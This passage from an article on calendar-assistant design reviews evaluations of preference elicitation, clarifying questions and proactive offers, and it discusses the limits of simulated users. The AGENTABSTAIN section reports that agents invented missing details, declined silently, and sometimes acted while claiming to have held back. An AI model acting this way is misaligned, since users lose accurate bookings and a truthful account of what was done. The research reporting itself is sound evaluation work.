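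A saving this small is hard to detect. Suppose Nadia makes six corrections a month without the questions and four with them, and the corrections occur independently. A test would need about 20 months of use with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty people, ten on each version, could provide that much use in two months. In practice the test would need more people, because some users correct their assistants far more often than others.

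### What the PTIME evaluations found

Berry and colleagues, who designed PTIME, tested whether eliciting preferences worked in practice, and their results give reason not to assume that it does. They examined five questions: whether the program would learn a known preference model from consistent feedback, how well users' setup answers matched their "true" preferences, how well the program learned from real people, whether it found good schedules fast enough, and how the whole system performed in real situations.

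The program learned the right model when given consistent artificial feedback, and it handled real meeting requests at an acceptable speed. But the preferences people stated during setup correlated only weakly with their true ones. The tests with people didn't show that a model built from a user's answers was better than a random one, or that learning from users' choices brought the model closer to their real preferences.

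Users were still satisfied. They found the suggested schedules reasonable from the start and trusted the system more over time. Berry and colleagues concluded that, in typical use, a poor model of users' preferences didn't reduce their satisfaction. They took this as a good sign for the system, and it probably was, but it also means that user satisfaction is almost no evidence that the elicitation worked.

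The users usually found an acceptable schedule among the first three, which helps to explain this result. If PTIME found ten candidate schedules, four of them acceptable, and listed them in random order, at least one acceptable schedule would appear in the first three places 83% of the time. With only two acceptable schedules the figure would be 53%, and with one it would be 30%. A random model can therefore score well on easy requests, where many schedules are acceptable, so a test needs plenty of hard requests to reveal its weakness.

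The measure of success also matters, because the top of the list is far more important to a scheduling assistant than the rest. Berry and colleagues compared rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. By this measure the learned ranking was inexact, yet the model became good at suggesting the schedules people liked most. If a model put Nadia's favourite of ten schedules first and the other nine in reverse order, ρ would be −0.45, even though she would find her favourite at the top.

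Berry and colleagues offered several explanations for the lack of a clear result. They had few participants and too little data for any learning to show. Many requests were too easy to show the difference between a good model and a bad one. The users' true preferences were hard to uncover, so the researchers had no reliable standard to compare the model with. People may also have picked the first schedule that was good enough. These explanations are plausible, and they make the result inconclusive rather than negative, but they aren't evidence that the setup questions helped.

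They still thought an accurate model was worth having, because a user who always finds the first suggestion acceptable might eventually let the assistant book without asking first. Nobody tested this, but an easy test would be to record how many bookings each user delegates completely, with and without the questions.

### Lessons from PTIME

The CALO project, which included PTIME, also tested each year what its software had learned. People used the system for a week, and an independent evaluator then compared a version that had learned from that week with one whose learning had been removed. The evaluator asked both versions questions, such as how to rank five possible times for a particular meeting, and scored the answers from 0 to 4.

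The comparison was sensible, but some of the scoring was too generous to guesses. The formula for ranking questions gave 2 points out of 4 to an answer uncorrelated with the right one, so a version that had no information about the user could get half marks. Some other questions had only two possible answers, and the evaluator asked three examples of each. A program that always gave the same answer would get exactly two of the three right 37.5% of the time, scoring 67%, which was above the target for the version that had learned. The participants also came from the developers' own institution and worked in a dedicated room instead of at their desks.

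*Evaluating user-adaptive systems* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) describes the more basic difficulty of collecting enough data without a fully working system in everyday use. Learning needs months of real requests, but few people will manage their real calendar with an unfinished program.

In a summary of a 2017 article he wrote with the PTIME team, Yorke-Smith says that the project paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and usable. Its experiments focused on how much learning improved the system's performance in a controlled setting that imitated real life. One of the article's six lessons is that testing a whole system can mislead researchers about one of its parts, and vice versa. For example, they couldn't tell from users' satisfaction with PTIME whether people liked the interface or the search program. Another lesson is that researchers have to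 test a system in real use when a laboratory can't reproduce what shapes users' behaviour. That seems bound to apply to questions, because how much a question bothers users depends on what they were doing when it arrived. Testing in real use requires much more development work, though, and the test fails if people find the system too hard to adopt.

### Learning about a user without asking

Li and colleagues, who developed the PEARL training method for calendar conflicts, also built a test that uses invented users because real data is scarce. They interviewed people in research laboratories and technology companies, studied real calendars, and described what each role typically involves and how someone in it sets priorities. A program then generated a year of meetings for each user and added conflicts that each had one right answer, and people checked the results.

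The main test used ten such users and 104 decisions for each. In each decision, the model had to accept one of five events scheduled for the same time and decline the other four. It had access to the organisation chart, the calendar and up to 20 earlier conflicts, but not to the rules behind the user's choices. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time.

| Model | Wrong decisions over the year | Fall in errors from first quarter to last |
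|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 35% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | −3% |
| Qwen3-4B after PEARL training | 12% | 76% |

The untrained models did much better than chance, so they could predict reasonably well what someone in a given job would put first. They learned little more about the individual. A longer history didn't reliably help, and one method that added a memory made 16% more errors in the last quarter than in the first.

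In PEARL's training, the reward for using the notebook of strategies was largest at the start of the year and shrank as the reward for ranking the right event near the top grew. This encouraged the model to work out the user's priorities first and apply them later. Ordinary training on correct examples reduced the error rate to 27%, with errors falling by about a third over the year. Some of the improvement under both methods may come from learning what the invented users tend to have in common, because the same program generated the training and test data. But PEARL's errors fell steeply during the year, which suggests that it was also learning about each user.

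The model could only accept or decline events and read or update its notebook, so it couldn't ask the user anything. PEARL is therefore an example of the version that learns only from feedback, and one that would be hard for an assistant that asks questions to beat. In one respect it is too hard to beat, since the model received feedback after every decision, while Nadia would let many of her assistant's mistakes pass. The obvious next experiment is to let the model ask the user about a priority, penalize it for each question, and see whether it reaches a 12% error rate sooner. If feedback is this plentiful, questions may help only in the first few weeks.

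### Going ahead when something is missing

Other tests measure whether a model notices that it shouldn't act yet. If every request in such a test were incomplete, an assistant that always asked would get full marks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing tasks. In one task, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other differs by one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or a record that contradicts the request. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and deciding at random whether to act can't score above 25%.

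They ran 17 models on 263 pairs. The best got 59.5% of them right and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models carried out 81% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back on only 59% of the ones where they should have. Two of the eight kinds of problem are especially relevant to a calendar:

| Model | Missing detail | Ambiguous action | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 33% | 60% |
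| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 33% | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 49% | 53% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 19% | 33% |

Each kind had only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted them once, so differences of a few points mean little. The tests also date from the first half of 2026, and later models may do better, though they won't necessarily be more careful. Successive GPT-5 models got better at carrying out tasks but worse at holding back.

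When the agents should have held back, most of their failures came from going ahead anyway. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. A scheduling assistant that does this might give Nadia's meeting a length she never mentioned, and she would have no way to tell which details were hers. In another 18% of cases, the agents took no action but didn't explain why, which would leave Nadia with no meeting and no question. In 3%, they acted and then claimed to have held back.

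When the problem became visible only during the task, the agent had already seen the evidence in 74% of the failures. Agents were also no more careful when taking an action that would change something than when only writing a report. So an assistant might well read a note about Nadia's school run and book Thursday at 16:00 anyway, and in that case telling it to search more thoroughly wouldn't help.

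A model can pass the test by either refusing or asking a clarifying question, so the test doesn't show whether models ask good questions. A calendar version could require a clarifying question by using pairs of tasks. One task in each pair would include a record of Nadia's Thursday commitments, and the assistant would have to book without asking. The other would leave out the record, and the assistant would have to ask about Thursday.

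Having more opportunities to ask doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' assistants went through whole series of tasks without learning the rules that mattered later, and one of the models in Gulati and colleagues' office sessions never asked a question.

### Stepping in too early

An assistant can also interrupt when it shouldn't. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch someone use a phone and offer help without being asked. Its 143 scenarios involve messages, scheduling and other everyday tasks. A language model plays the user and has to open apps and move between screens as a person would. The assistant can look at everything but needs the user's permission to change anything, so each offer is also a yes-or-no question.

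| Model | Turns with an offer | Offers accepted | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 78% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19% | 67% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 70% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 18% | 3% |

GPT-5's acceptance rate was only slightly lower than Claude's, but it made more than twice as many offers, so the user had to deal with about 8.4 unsuccessful offers per 100 turns, compared with 2.8 for Claude. Despite making more offers, GPT-5 completed fewer scenarios. Making few offers isn't enough either, since Gemma did so and most of its offers were no use.

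Nathani and colleagues also counted how often the user ignored an offer and went to look something up first. This happened with 18% of Claude's offers, 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of Gemma's. For example, the assistant might offer to schedule a meeting based on an email when the user has seen only the first line in a notification. If it had waited until she had read the email, she could have answered at once. The measure is useful because it separates badly timed offers from unwanted ones, and a calendar assistant could record the same thing when Nadia opens her email before answering a question.

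### How far to trust simulated users

Most of the recent evidence in favour of well-chosen questions, including the results for REVOIR and iPLEASE, comes from tests without live users. With simulated users, researchers can run thousands of meetings in an afternoon and know exactly what each user wanted, which the PTIME researchers could not do with real people. But simulated users differ from people in ways that usually make asking questions look better than it is.

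The most obvious difference between simulated and real users is patience. A simulated user has no other work and will answer the fortieth question as readily as the first unless someone programs it to lose interest. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't get tired, have moods, multitask or differ in how much they trust the assistant. Some real users would accept an offer without checking it, and others would refuse a good one because it came at a bad time. A fixed penalty per question only partly corrects for this because it leaves out users who give up and stop reading.

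Simulated users may also be too consistent. In the earlier example, asking Nadia about mornings is worth 1.8 points if her answers are always right, but only 0.6 if they are right eight times in ten. With a bother cost of 1 point, the question would pass a test with a perfectly consistent simulated user even though it isn't worth asking a real user who makes that many mistakes.

A designer can estimate how inconsistent people are by asking some of them the same either/or question twice, a few weeks apart. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the two answers will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. So if 18% of the pairs differ, the simulated users should give wrong answers about 10% of the time. This estimate will be too low if people misread the question the same way both times.

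The difference in self-knowledge is harder to correct. A simulated user typically answers from a written list of goals or preferences, whereas Nadia may not know why she avoids late meetings, or may have no view about them until the assistant asks. Adding random errors to a simulated user's answers doesn't reproduce this, because the answers are still based on a fixed preference. At least some simulated users should have no preference on some subjects and be easily led by the wording of the question.

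PTIME's evaluations allow a small comparison between real and simulated users. The program visibly learned only from artificial feedback, but the shortage of human data could explain that. The smart-speaker experiment mentioned earlier offers a more direct comparison, and its simulated people accepted interruptions at different rates from the people in the original field study. Another possible problem is that models make individuals seem too typical of their group, as Zhong and colleagues found. If simulated users are all fairly typical, an assistant that assumes everyone is typical will do well on them and have little need to ask.

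Nathani and colleagues found that their ranking of assistants stayed the same when a different language model played the user. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of model. It is weaker evidence that the ranking would hold with real users, because the models may all lack the same things that real users have, such as a report due at five o'clock.

Simulated users are most trustworthy for finding faults in the assistant that don't depend on human behaviour, such as asking for a detail already in the request or forgetting an answer. They can also help narrow twenty designs down to two or three. Before relying on them further, a designer should collect a few weeks of data from real users and check whether the simulated users ignore questions, contradict themselves and make corrections about as often as real users do. If they don't, the designer can't use the simulation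 to determine how many questions are too many.

### Signs of bad questions in everyday use

Once people are using an assistant, nobody knows the right answer to each request, but the log contains plenty of clues:

| What Nadia does | Likely problem | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses questions she used to answer | Too many questions, or bad timing | Whether she answers the same ones during a break |
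| Opens her email or calendar before answering | The question came too early or left out a fact she needed | What she looked up |
| Gives the same answer almost every time | The assistant should know by now | Whether it stored the earlier answers |
| Answers, then moves the meeting anyway | The question was about the wrong thing | Why she moved it |
| Makes the same correction again and again | Too few questions, or no learning from corrections | Whether asking for her reason would have prevented the later ones |
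| Checks every booking herself | She has stopped trusting it to ask when it should | Which booking surprised her |

The most useful record is the slot the assistant would have booked without an answer, which it can note before each question without showing Nadia. Suppose her answers to 50 questions changed only two bookings. At 20 seconds each, the questions took 1,000 seconds, or 500 for each changed booking, while moving a meeting takes her 90 seconds. Those questions were worth asking only if the two mistakes would have been serious, if she wouldn't have noticed them in time, or if her answers will also improve later bookings.

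Asking too little is much harder to detect. An assistant that never asks will have no dismissed questions, and if Nadia puts up with bad slots, it will have few corrections either, so its log will look excellent. The only way to detect the problem is to pick some past bookings at random and ask her how well they suited her compared with the other times that were free. Five of these checks a month at 20 seconds each would take 100 seconds, more than half the time the questions saved in the break-even example, so it makes sense to check a small sample of users instead of everyone.
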